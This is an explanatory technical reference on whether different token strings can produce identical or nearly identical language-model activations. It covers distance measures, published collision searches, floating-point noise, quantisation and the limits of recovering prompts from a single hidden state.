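# Different Token Strings with Almost Identical Activations in Language Models

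## Activations, distances and what a near-collision is

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. For each point in the text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and it makes its prediction from such vectors alone. These vectors are the model's activations. Researchers who want to find out what an activation stands for sometimes look for a text that would produce it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely give two different activations. Exceptions can exist only for special settings of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a model that starts from random weights has zero probability of reaching one. In principle, then, an activation belongs to only one text. But a search for a text that approximately matches a given activation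 often ends at a text about something else.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text whose activations line up with a target activation. They printed some of the results beside the passages the targets came from. One passage, from a news story about breast milk, stops at the words "milk from different mothers contained". The closest of the 64 texts their system wrote for it is about gut microbes and includes the words "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". It scored 0.88 on a measure whose maximum is 1, while the best match in a ten-million-token sample of web text scored 0.47. For a passage on module efficiency and balance-of-system costs (the vocabulary of solar power), a text on solar electricity scored 0.89 and a text on offshore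 wind 0.88. For a passage on the financial crisis of 2008–2009, a text on that crisis and a text on the 2020 recession both scored 0.81. The team drew these examples at random, with a fixed seed, from the middle half of its results, so they are probably typical. The texts on a different topic tend to keep the structure of the original's last clause, often including its last word.

### From text to activations

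A model receives text as a token string, a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary of Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32,000 tokens, and that of Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000. The model replaces each token with a vector learned in training and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, based partly on the vector already there and partly on the vectors at earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention. The activation at a position is the vector that the model holds there after a given layer. Papers also call it a hidden state or a residual stream state. In Qwen3.6-27B an activation has 5,120 numbers, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues took theirs after layer 42.

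Attention in these models runs in one direction, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. It can't depend on the next token, because the model has to predict that token from it. So if each word is one token, "the shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at ten" have identical activations at their first four positions and can differ only at the fifth. This is expected, since the fourth activation belongs to the string "the shop opens at", which both share.

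Only the activation at the final position, called the last-token state, depends on the whole prompt. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) focuses on this state for that reason and because the model computes the next token from it.

### One vector, or a vector at every position

Suppose someone has the activation at every position of a ten-token prompt, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The first activation depends only on the first token, so they can run the model on every possible first token and keep the one whose activation matches. They can then find each later token the same way, using the tokens already recovered, for at most 320,000 trials in all. SipIt, a recovery algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this procedure with a method for guessing good candidates early.

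Someone who has only the last-token state cannot check a guess one token at a time. There are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings over that vocabulary, and the vector depends on all ten tokens together, so the searcher cannot confirm the first token before the other nine are in place. A clever search need not try every string, but it cannot tell when part of its answer is right. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last-token state is enough in principle to recover the string, but their algorithm, SipIt, requires the activations at every position. They leave an efficient method for the single vector to future work.

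Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, confuses the two situations. The paper defines a symbol for the last-token state and, in the next paragraph, describes SipIt as an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from that state, but SipIt doesn't do that. The mistake matters for privacy, Bell's subject, because a system that stores one vector per document exposes much less to this kind of attack than one that stores a vector per token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, keep the cases apart. They contrast their own problem, recovering text from a sequence of per-token activations, with older work on recovering a text from a single vector that summarises it, and they point out that the sequence lets them solve the problem position by position.

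The breast-milk, solar and financial-crisis examples all belong to the one-vector situation.

### Exact and approximate matches

Let f(s) be the activation that a token string s produces at a chosen layer and position. A collision is a pair of different strings with exactly the same activation, and f is injective if it has no collisions. Neither definition depends on the distance between activations, so two strings whose activations differ only in the ninth decimal place of one coordinate out of 5,120 do not collide.

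A near-collision is a pair of different token strings whose activations differ by no more than a stated tolerance, ε. The word "stated" matters here, since any two strings are a near-collision for a large enough ε. For a single target activation h, the tolerance set is the collection of all strings that come within the tolerance of it:

{ s : D(f(s), h) ≤ ε }

Here D is the distance measure the researcher has chosen. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) studies this set under the name ε-preimage, and proposes that an activation carries the information that all the strings in its tolerance set have in common. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a very small model to count how often a letter occurs in a string, then examined a first-layer activation for a string with three g's. Before one step of that layer's computation, some strings with four g's were as close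 to the target activation as strings with three. After that step, only strings with three were within the tolerance. In the next layer, at the position from which the model produces its answer, strings matched whether the letter being counted was g, c or m, as long as the count was the same. The matching strings still have slightly different activations, but the tolerance ignores those differences.

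Huang and colleagues chose both D and ε, and varied ε until the strings in the set showed a coherent concept. This is a reasonable way to look for meaning, but it makes the size of a tolerance set depend on the researcher's choice as well as the model. They include a string if its activation at any position comes within the tolerance, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues likewise score a text by its best position. If a text's best match is at its twentieth token, the tokens after it don't affect the result.

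The separation margin of a set of strings is the smallest distance between the activations of any two of them. von Strauss estimates it for large collections of prompts. On a finite set, injectivity means only that the margin is above zero, not that it is large. If the tolerance is smaller than the margin, the tolerance set of any string's own activation contains no other string from the collection. If the tolerance is larger, at least one string's tolerance set also contains another string from the collection. Setting the tolerance ε to zero would exclude these other strings, but computers round their arithmetic, and even SipIt in practice accepts a candidate token when its activation falls within a small ball around the target.

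### Four measures

Take two activations a and b, each with n numbers. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)² )

Raw distance does not account for scale, so a distance of 1 may be tiny at one layer and large at another. Von Strauss finds that raw distances tend to grow with depth simply because the activations get longer. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the length of the target activation, and in two of their experiments they set ε at a tenth of that length.

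The mean squared error is the square of the Euclidean distance divided by n:

MSE(a, b) = d(a, b)² / n

Mean squared error ranks candidates the same way Euclidean distance does and leaves out the same things, but its values look much smaller. Słowikowski and Majewski stop each search early once the mean squared error drops below 10⁻⁴. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, that is a Euclidean distance of about 0.28. Nikolaou and colleagues use a Euclidean distance of 10⁻⁶ as their threshold for a collision. The two thresholds serve different purposes, and comparing only their exponents makes them look much closer than they are.

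The cosine measures whether two activations point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, its distance from zero. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It leaves out length altogether. In practice it has a second weakness, which is that activations from one model tend to share a large common component, and this pushes nearly all cosines up towards 1. In *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a paper on fitting a memory to an already trained model, the activations for "wife" and "brother" have a cosine of 0.99, and those for "Paris" and "London" 0.98, though the model continues "My wife is" and "My brother is" differently. A raw cosine of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that two strings mean the same.

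The centred cosine subtracts an average activation, μ, from both vectors before taking the cosine:

cos(a − μ, b − μ)

This removes much of the shared component, and the scores of 0.81 to 0.89 quoted earlier use this measure. It still leaves out the length of what remains after the subtraction. It also depends on the data used to compute μ. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the average from their English training data throughout, including for their tests on Russian, Thai and computer code.

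The gut-microbe text's cosine of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. If the two centred activations had the same length, the distance between them would be about half that length. This is far too large to pass a collision test with a threshold of 10⁻⁶, but very close by the standard of what a corpus search finds. Some of the apparent conflict between the theorem and the searches arises because "match" is used for both degrees of closeness.

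All four measures also treat every coordinate alike, which Huang and colleagues concede may not be the best choice. A model's predictions respond strongly to a change in some directions and hardly at all to the same change in others. Bell approximates the effect of a small change δ on the predicted next token as ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F weights each direction by how much the prediction responds to it. The squared Euclidean distance, δᵀδ, has no such weights, so the model may continue a string differently from the target even when the distance between them is small.

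### Three strings in two dimensions

A toy model illustrates the definitions. Its activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and all values are made up. The target is the last-token activation of "the shop opens at nine", and the average activation μ is (2, 4).

| String | Activation | Euclidean distance | Mean squared error | Cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shop opens at nine | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
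| the shop closes at nine | (3.3, 3.6) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| the shop is open from nine | (4.5, 6) | 2.5 | 3.125 | 1 | 0.781 |

The map is injective on these three strings, since no two activations are equal. With Euclidean distance and a tolerance of zero, only the original fits. The separation margin is 0.5, the distance between the activations for "opens" and "closes", so any tolerance below 0.5 singles out the original. With a tolerance of 1, the "closes" string also fits, even though it says the opposite of the original. Any reader would prefer the paraphrase, but it is five times as far from the original and fits only when the tolerance reaches 2.5.

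The cosine reverses the order of the two wrong strings. The paraphrase's activation is exactly 1.5 times the target, so it has the same direction and a cosine of 1, while "closes" has a cosine of 0.995. A test that required a cosine of 1 would accept both the correct string and the paraphrase, even though they don't collide. Centring reverses the order again and puts "closes" well ahead, but this depends on the average. With μ at (3, 3) instead, the two wrong strings tie at 0.894.

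Rankings shift in this way in real experiments too. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 64 target activations to compare two older search methods, GCG and EPO, which look for a matching string by repeatedly swapping tokens. By plain cosine, GCG led by 0.034, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. When they rescored the same strings by centred cosine, GCG's lead disappeared, with a difference of −0.006 (interval −0.045 to 0.033). Both methods had searched on plain cosine, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better if it searched on centred cosine.

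## Searches for collisions among ordinary prompts

The proof that two different prompts almost surely have different activations doesn't establish how far apart those activations are. To measure this, a researcher has to run a trained model on a large collection of texts, record the last-token state for each, and compute the distance between every pair. Nikolaou and colleagues did this to check their theorem on real models. Von Strauss did it to estimate how close real models come to a collision.

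### Five billion pairs

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from English Wikipedia, the web-text collection C4, the mixed collection The Pile, and Python code on GitHub. They compared the resulting pairs, about 5 billion, at every layer in models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and found no collisions.

The paper's plots mark the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶, but the test it describes compares two activations number by number and treats them as equal only if every number agrees to about one part in 100,000. No two different prompts had activations that counted as equal under this test in any model. The table gives the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts. TinyStories-33M is a very small model trained on simple children's stories.

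| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Nikolaou and colleagues report the last-layer minimum for three of these models again in a comparison with quantised copies, and the figures differ without explanation. The first and second figures are 0.620 and 1.274 for Llama, 1.274 and 1.136 for Mistral, and 9.020 and 8.780 for Phi. Adding more prompts for one table can't by itself explain this, because extra prompts can only lower a minimum, and the second figure is higher for Llama but lower for the other two. Two separate samples could explain it, since a minimum over 5 billion pairs depends on a single pair. A copying error is also possible, as 1.274 appears under Mistral in one table and under Llama in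 the other. The printed examples fit the second set of figures better. They include a Llama pair at 1.274 and a Mistral pair at 1.146, and if that Mistral pair was in the sample, Mistral's minimum can't have been 1.274.

The exact values are uncertain, by a factor of two for Llama, but their order of magnitude is reliable. The last-layer minimum is around 1 for Llama and Mistral and around 9 for Phi. Even the lowest of these is 620,000 times the threshold.

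In Llama and Mistral, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pairs were mostly snippets of Python code that differed only by a few newlines at the end. Among the pairs they inspected, no two prompts with clearly different content came as close. The minimum distance therefore probably depends a lot on how much near-duplicate boilerplate the collection contains, and would be larger in a cleaner collection.

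### Every possible next token

A random sample can miss collisions by chance, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran an exhaustive test on a small set of prompts. They took the 10 prompts with the closest last-token states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared the resulting states. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model and show results for GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 1B. Again they found no collisions.

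The number of pairs shows that they compared only continuations of the same prompt, so the two strings in each pair differed only in their last token. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, which make about 34 billion pairs per prompt. Ten prompts give 343 billion pairs, which matches the count. Comparing continuations across all ten prompts would have required about 3.4 trillion pairs. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so the same procedure gives roughly 13 billion pairs.

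A difference in the last token is the easiest for the last-token state to reflect, because the vector at that position starts out as the last token's own vector. A difference earlier in the prompt can reach the last position only through attention. A harder test would have been to append the same token to two of the ten close prompts and compare the results, but the number of pairs compared is too small to include such pairs.

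Two smaller experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues show how much the position of the difference between prompts matters. In the first, they appended "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia. These prompts all have the same last token, and the model continues each with "dog". In the second, they wrote short lists of worked examples, either translations into French or additions, and varied only the separator between question and answer (an arrow, a colon, an equals sign or a hyphen). These prompts end in the separator, so their last tokens differ, though the answer is the same. The table gives the smallest distances, using the translation prompts for the second experiment.

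| Model | Same ending, first layer | Same ending, last layer | Different separator, first layer | Different separator, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 6.227 | 0.694 | 4.202 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.012 | 3.494 | 0.207 | 2.348 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.087 | 18.913 | 4.375 | 17.328 |

After one layer, the prompts with different last tokens were 15 to 50 times farther apart than the prompts with the same ending. By the last layer, the same-ending prompts were slightly farther apart. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia passages make about 50 million pairs and the separator prompts only about 140,000, and more pairs tend to give a smaller minimum distance. But the number of pairs is the same at every layer, so it doesn't explain why the first-layer gap disappeared by the last layer. Both experiments also show that a model can predict the same next token from activations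 that are far apart, so a shared prediction isn't evidence of a near-collision.

### Near-collisions at three tolerances

Von Strauss took prompts from 100,000 IMDB film reviews and C4 web pages and ran them through Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt length, von Strauss cut the texts to that many tokens and dropped the shorter ones, so the sets for long prompts contain fewer than 100,000. Every prompt in a set has the same length, which excludes the near-duplicates with extra newlines that Nikolaou and colleagues found.

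No two prompts had identical activations at any layer of any model in full precision, by which von Strauss means bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The absence of collisions is slightly stronger evidence in bf16 than it would be with 32-bit numbers, because bf16 rounds more nearby values to the same number.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss also computed the share of pairs within a distance of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² of each other. Near-collisions appeared only at 10⁻² and only in the shallow layers, and there were none by the middle of the network. Nikolaou and colleagues used other texts and the base version of the model, and their results agree. Their closest pair after the first layer was 0.001 apart, which is within 10⁻² but not within 10⁻⁴. Their closest pair at the middle layer was 0.129 apart, which is outside all three tolerances.

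Von Strauss gives these rates only as a heatmap, which shows where near-collisions occur more clearly than how common they are. The strictest tolerance, 10⁻⁶, also adds little to the test for exact equality. In bf16, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so two activations with entries of that size are either identical or much more than 10⁻⁶ apart.

Von Strauss measures overall separation by finding the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and taking the 1st percentile of those distances. For 99% of the prompts, the nearest neighbour is at least that far away. Von Strauss doesn't use the minimum distance because a single odd pair can determine it. The percentile summarises the hard cases better, but it leaves out the closest pairs, which matter most in a search for near-collisions.

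### Why distances grow with depth

In all four models in the first table, the smallest distance grows with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues take this to mean that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. Von Strauss's simpler explanation is that the activations get longer, often sharply in the last few layers. If two vectors both double in length and keep the same angle, the distance between them doubles too. When von Strauss divided each layer's margin by the average length of the activations there, the result was roughly constant across layers. Llama models had larger normalised margins than Qwen models at comparable depths, and models of different sizes within a family had similar ones.

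The length of the activation vectors probably doesn't explain all of the growth in the strict minimum. In Llama-3.1-8B the minimum grew 129-fold between the first and the middle layer but only about fivefold from there to the last, while length rises sharply at the end. Attention may account for the early growth. The pairs closest after one layer probably share their last few tokens, and differences farther back need several layers to have much effect on the last position. The prompts about the lazy dog fit this pattern, as they are very close after one layer and well separated by the last.

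Nikolaou and colleagues took 100 prompts, added 1,000 different single tokens to each, and found the smallest distance between the resulting activations in GPT-2 small. The average of these smallest distances, or margins, rose at each of the 12 layers, from 1.85 to 4.64. They report a rank correlation of 0.45 between the average margin and anisotropy, a measure of how far a set of vectors stretches along one direction, and suggest that anisotropy may help to keep activations apart. But because the average margin rises at every layer, its rank correlation with anisotropy is the same as the rank correlation between anisotropy and layer number. The margins are also raw distances, so the growing length of the activations affects them. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether stretched sets of activations are better separated.

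### Longer prompts

Measurements don't show long prompts lying closer together than short ones, even though a long prompt has to fit more tokens into a vector of the same size. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 1B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest, average and largest distances all rise while prompts are short and then level off. Von Strauss compared last-layer activations at seven prompt lengths from 16 to 512 tokens and found that the margins, divided by the average length of the activation vectors, stay fairly stable.

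Another measure von Strauss used does fall with prompt length. For two prompts of equal length, von Strauss divided the distance between their activations by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. Von Strauss computed this distance per changed token for 50,000 random pairs and took the 1st percentile, which shrank as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss concludes that the same edit has a slightly smaller effect in a longer prompt.

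The conclusion may be right, but this measurement doesn't test it. The paired texts are random and differ at almost every position, so the number of changed tokens is close to the prompt length. If the distance between the activations stays the same, going from 16 tokens to 512 would cut the distance per changed token to about a thirty-second, even if changing a single token had as much effect in long prompts as in short ones. A direct test would change one token in a long prompt and measure how far the activation moves.

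### What 10⁻⁶ means at the scale of an activation

Distances depend on how long the activations are, so a fixed threshold means little without that length. *Prometheus Mind* gives a length of about 700 for activations in Qwen3-4B, which have 2,560 numbers each. If the length were spread evenly, each number would be about 14 in size, where neighbouring values in the 32-bit format are about 10⁻⁶ apart. Two activations that differed by this smallest step in just two numbers would already be more than 10⁻⁶ apart.

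At this scale, nearly any two activations that don't round to the same vector will be above the threshold, so it means little that the minima of Nikolaou and colleagues are far above it. The ratio of the distance to the length of the activations would be more informative. If the last-layer activations in Llama-3.1-8B have a length of 100 or more, a minimum of 0.620 is about 0.6% of that length or less, even though it is 620,000 times the threshold.

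Von Strauss reports one such ratio for a small GPT-2 trained from scratch. Its last-layer margin stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04 of the average activation length throughout training, so 99% of the prompts were at least about a fifth of that length from their nearest neighbour. Another useful comparison is with the noise floor, the distance between two computations of the same prompt's activation, because a search can't reliably separate prompts whose activations are closer together than that.

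### Why plainly different words have a cosine above 0.95

Cosines between activations cluster near 1, so cosine similarity doesn't solve the problem of scale, even though it ignores length.

One is how the cosine relates to distance. If two vectors have the same length, and r is the distance between them divided by that length, then

cos = 1 − r²/2

Two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.98 when the distance between them is a fifth of that length, and 0.955 when it is three tenths. Activations as far apart as the nearest neighbours in von Strauss's GPT-2 can therefore have a cosine close to 1.

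The other reason is that most activations in a model share a component. For example, two activations might each be the sum of the same vector of length 10 and a separate vector of length 1, with all three vectors at right angles to each other. Their cosine is then 100/101, or about 0.99, but subtracting the shared vector reduces it to 0. A shared component explains the cosine of 0.99 between "wife" and "brother" in *Prometheus Mind*, where "city" and "profession" have a cosine of 0.97.

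*Prometheus Mind* also tries to measure the shared part. It reports that the three largest components of the activations for words like these held 86% of the variance, and it treats them as what the words have in common. The components probably describe ways in which the words differ, because the analysis probably subtracted the average first, as is usual, which would have removed most of the shared part. If every pair in a set of vectors has a cosine of at least 0.97, a single direction must hold at least 97% of their total squared length, but the largest component held only 49%. The cosines themselves are better evidence for a large shared component, though they come from a single model.

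The activations still contain information that distinguishes the words. A small network trained to amplify it lowered the average cosine between different words from 0.98 to 0.09. Because 0.09 was also the training target, this result mainly shows that the network could find a difference to amplify. A search that stops once the raw cosine reaches 0.95, or even 0.98, could return the wrong word.

### Strings that no sample contains

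Both studies sampled ordinary text, and von Strauss points out that 100,000 texts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Suppose, for example, that one ten-token string in a trillion falls within the tolerance of a given activation. Among 5 billion random pairs, the expected number of matches is 0.005, so the sample would almost certainly contain none. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings, so about 10³³ would match.

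Random sampling would almost never find these strings, but a search that optimises for closeness to the target might, and it can produce strings that nobody would write. Some strings in the 343 billion pairs are strange, but each of those is an ordinary prompt with one odd token at the end. For the breast-milk passage, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' system generated text that scored far above the best match in their sample of web text, which suggests how much closer a directed method can get.

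The theorem covers optimised strings too, so a search will almost surely not find an exact collision, but the samples can't show how close it could come. Adding strings to a collection can't raise the smallest distance in it, so the smallest distance in a sample is an upper limit on the true minimum. Von Strauss also did not test whether the margins predict how well an attack can recover a prompt, leaving that to later work.

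## Experiments with rounding, quantisation and added noise

The theorem that different prompts almost surely have different activations treats each activation as a vector of real numbers, with unlimited decimal places. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so two activations that differ in theory can become identical when stored, and the same prompt can give slightly different activations on two machines.

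### How a computer stores an activation

Language models mostly use two number formats, float32 with 32 bits and bfloat16 (bf16) with 16. Both write a number as a sign, a power of two, and a fraction that places the number between that power of two and the next. Both use one bit for the sign and eight for the power of two, so they cover almost the same range. That leaves 23 bits for the fraction in float32 and only seven in bf16. Between any power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, while float32 has about 8.4 million. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number:

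| Size of the number | Gap in bf16 | Gap in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00000012 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 | 0.00000095 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 0.0000076 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 8 | 0.00012 |

In bf16, 100.1 and 100.2 both round to 100, while 100.3 rounds to 100.5. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by 1/256 to 1/128 of the number itself.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine adds 100, 0.2 and 0.2 and rounds to bf16 after each step. If it starts with 100 + 0.2, it gets 100.2, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.2 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.2 + 0.2, it gets 0.4, and adding 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100.5.

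### The noise floor

Each entry of an activation comes from sums over thousands of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) split among many parallel threads. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model output repeatable, explains that GPU programs choose how to split a sum according to the size of their input. That size varies with traffic because a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The GPU may therefore add the same prompt's numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences pass from layer to layer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies variation in batch size as the most common source of numerical noise. Other sources include the reuse of stored results from earlier requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that higher precision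 reduces the problem because it rounds less.

Most measurements so far are of a model's outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* compared thousands of completions from OpenAI's service, requested with fixed random seeds. The completions rarely diverged, and did so at a small number of token positions. Comparing text can miss numerical differences, since a model can compute slightly different numbers and still choose the same word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares token probabilities across repeated runs, which reveals differences too small to change the chosen token. As a rule of thumb, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) puts the differences in the underlying sums at a few units in the last place, meaning a few gaps between neighbouring representable values.

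For activations, the quantity that matters is the noise floor. If A and B are two numerical conditions (two batch sizes, say, or two kinds of GPU), the noise floor η for a set of prompts is the largest distance between a prompt's two activations,

‖f_A(s) − f_B(s)‖

over the prompts s in the set. Output measurements don't give this number directly, but the rule of thumb allows a rough estimate. If every entry of an activation shifts by one gap, the activation moves by between 0.4% and 0.8% of its length in bf16, and by about a ten-millionth of its length in float32. The true figure could be lower, since many entries may not change at all, or higher, since errors build up over dozens of layers.

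By this estimate, the noise floor for a float32 activation of length 100 would be around 10⁻⁵, ten times the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶ that Nikolaou and colleagues use. A search with that threshold could reject the correct prompt if it ran on different hardware from the model that produced the target. In bf16, the floor for the same activation would be 0.4 to 0.8. The closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 apart, so if activations there have a length of about 100, changing the batch could move an activation as far as changing the prompt. Most pairs of prompts are much farther apart. The margin in the small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained, about a fifth of the activation length, is at least 25 times the bf16 estimate.

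The noise floor also limits the choice of tolerance. Suppose a search has a target computed under condition A, runs its own model under condition B, and knows that different prompts are at least m apart under B. The correct prompt lands within η of the target, and every other prompt in the set stays at least m − η away. A tolerance ε that accepts only the correct prompt must therefore satisfy

η ≤ ε < m − η

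Such a tolerance exists only if the noise floor is below half the separation margin. The recovery guarantee that Nikolaou and colleagues prove for SipIt has the same limit on noise.

### More prompts than vectors

In a computer, some long prompts must collide exactly. The argument is this reference's own calculation. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and in bf16 each takes 16 bits, so a stored activation takes 65,536 bits and can have at most 2^65,536 different values. The vocabulary that Nikolaou and colleagues list for this model has 128,255 tokens, so each token in a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 2^16.97. The number of prompts with n tokens exceeds the number of stored activations when

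n > 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862

There are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than there are values for the last-token state, so at least two of them must share one. At 4,000 tokens, an average of about 10^704 prompts share each value. The same calculation for other formats gives these lengths:

| Bits per number | Length at which collisions become unavoidable |
|---|---|
| 4 | 966 tokens |
| 8 | 1,932 tokens |
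| 16 (bf16) | 3,863 tokens |
| 32 (float32) | 7,725 tokens |

All of these lengths are well within Llama-3.1's limit of about 128,000 tokens. Collisions probably become unavoidable at even shorter lengths, because the count includes many vectors that never occur as activations, such as those whose entries are all extremely large. If each coordinate took only 1,024 values, collisions would be unavoidable from 2,414 tokens.

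Almost all of the prompts in this count are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Sensible texts would also outnumber the possible stored activations, but only at a greater length. If each token had just eight plausible continuations, or three bits, this would happen at 21,846 tokens. The argument doesn't identify two prompts that collide, and searching for a pair could be infeasible.

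The argument applies only to a single vector. If a system stores an activation for every position, each additional token takes only 17 bits to specify but adds 65,536 bits of storage, so the possible prompts never outnumber the possible records.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about activations as real vectors. There are infinitely many real vectors, so a finite set of prompts can always have distinct ones. The count uses the stored activations, which are rounded. For example, bf16 stores both 100.1 and 100.2 as 100. Computers also round at every step inside the model, so a stored activation isn't simply the exact one rounded once, but the count depends only on how many bits the final activation has.

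The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to any model that runs on a computer. It holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses. Weights in a computer lie on a finite grid, which itself has measure zero. The same problem arises in training, where the theorem assumes exact updates to the weights but a computer rounds each one. Von Strauss acknowledges this and presents the result as a description of the continuous ideal.

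### Prompts that converge as they get longer

Before the injectivity theorem appeared, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had found a way to construct nearly colliding prompts. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, they proved that the last-token states of a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance.

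As a simplified case, suppose an attention step averages the vectors at all n positions equally. One more copy of the last token shifts the average by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between that token's vector and the average so far. As n grows, the shift eventually becomes too small to change the rounded value of any coordinate. The stored activations are then identical, even though the real-valued ones still differ. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse and report that in low-precision formats it appears even in relatively short sequences.

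They started from failures in Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models. When they asked it for the last element of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the sequence reached about 300 elements. It did better when they put the zero first and asked for the first element, when they added a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one, and when they alternated ones and zeros. These failures are weak evidence of collisions, because a model can give the same answer from activations that are far apart, and the effect of the hint suggests that information about the zero could still reach the final position.

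The later collision searches didn't settle how often this happens, because they sampled ordinary text, which rarely repeats one token hundreds of times. Nikolaou and colleagues did find similar pairs, code snippets with extra newlines, but the activations were still about 1 apart in the last layer of Llama and Mistral. Von Strauss used prompts of equal length, which excludes such pairs.

### Quantised weights

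Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, and it can apply to a model's weights or to its activations. A model with weights θ maps a prompt s to activations f_θ(s). Quantising the weights with a rounding function Q changes this map, though the new activations f_Q(θ)(s) can still have full resolution. Quantising the activations gives Q(f_θ(s)), the original model's output after rounding, which can merge values that were distinct.

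Nikolaou and colleagues tested three models with weights quantised to a 4-bit floating-point format and to 8-bit integers, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between last-layer activations.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Float32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

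Quantisation increased the minimum distance in every case, and they conclude that it more than doubles this distance and so preserves the separation between prompts. The distance more than doubled with 8-bit weights in all three models, but with 4-bit weights it did so only in Phi. The 4-bit increase was 1.8-fold for Llama and 1.5-fold for Mistral. They also ran 4-bit versions of two larger models, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-70B, and found last-layer minima of 8.759 and 3.975. These distances are well above zero, but they give no full-precision figures for these models, so it is unclear whether quantisation increased them.

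A larger minimum distance doesn't necessarily mean that a quantised model separates prompts better, because the activations may have become longer, as with the growth across layers. Also, if coarser weights pushed prompts apart, the 4-bit models should have larger minima than the 8-bit ones, but theirs are smaller in every row. The safer conclusion is that rounding the weights didn't bring any sampled prompts together, which fits with SipIt's exact recovery of short prompts from 4-bit models.

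### Quantised activations

Von Strauss left the models alone and rounded their activations. The procedure takes the last-token states from the bf16 model and finds the largest absolute value R of any coordinate, over all prompts, at a given layer. It then rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step δ:

δ = 2R / (2^b − 1)

where b is the number of bits. For 8 bits the step is R/127.5, and for 4 bits it is R/7.5.

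No two prompts collided at 8 bits in any model. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers, which is a tiny share of the up to 5 billion pairs per layer. These collisions may involve far fewer than 1,713 prompts, since 60 prompts that all round to the same vector would make 1,770 pairs. Von Strauss gives 512 tokens as the base length for measurements across layers. If these prompts were that long, the counting argument can't explain the 4-bit collisions, because collisions become unavoidable only at 966 tokens.

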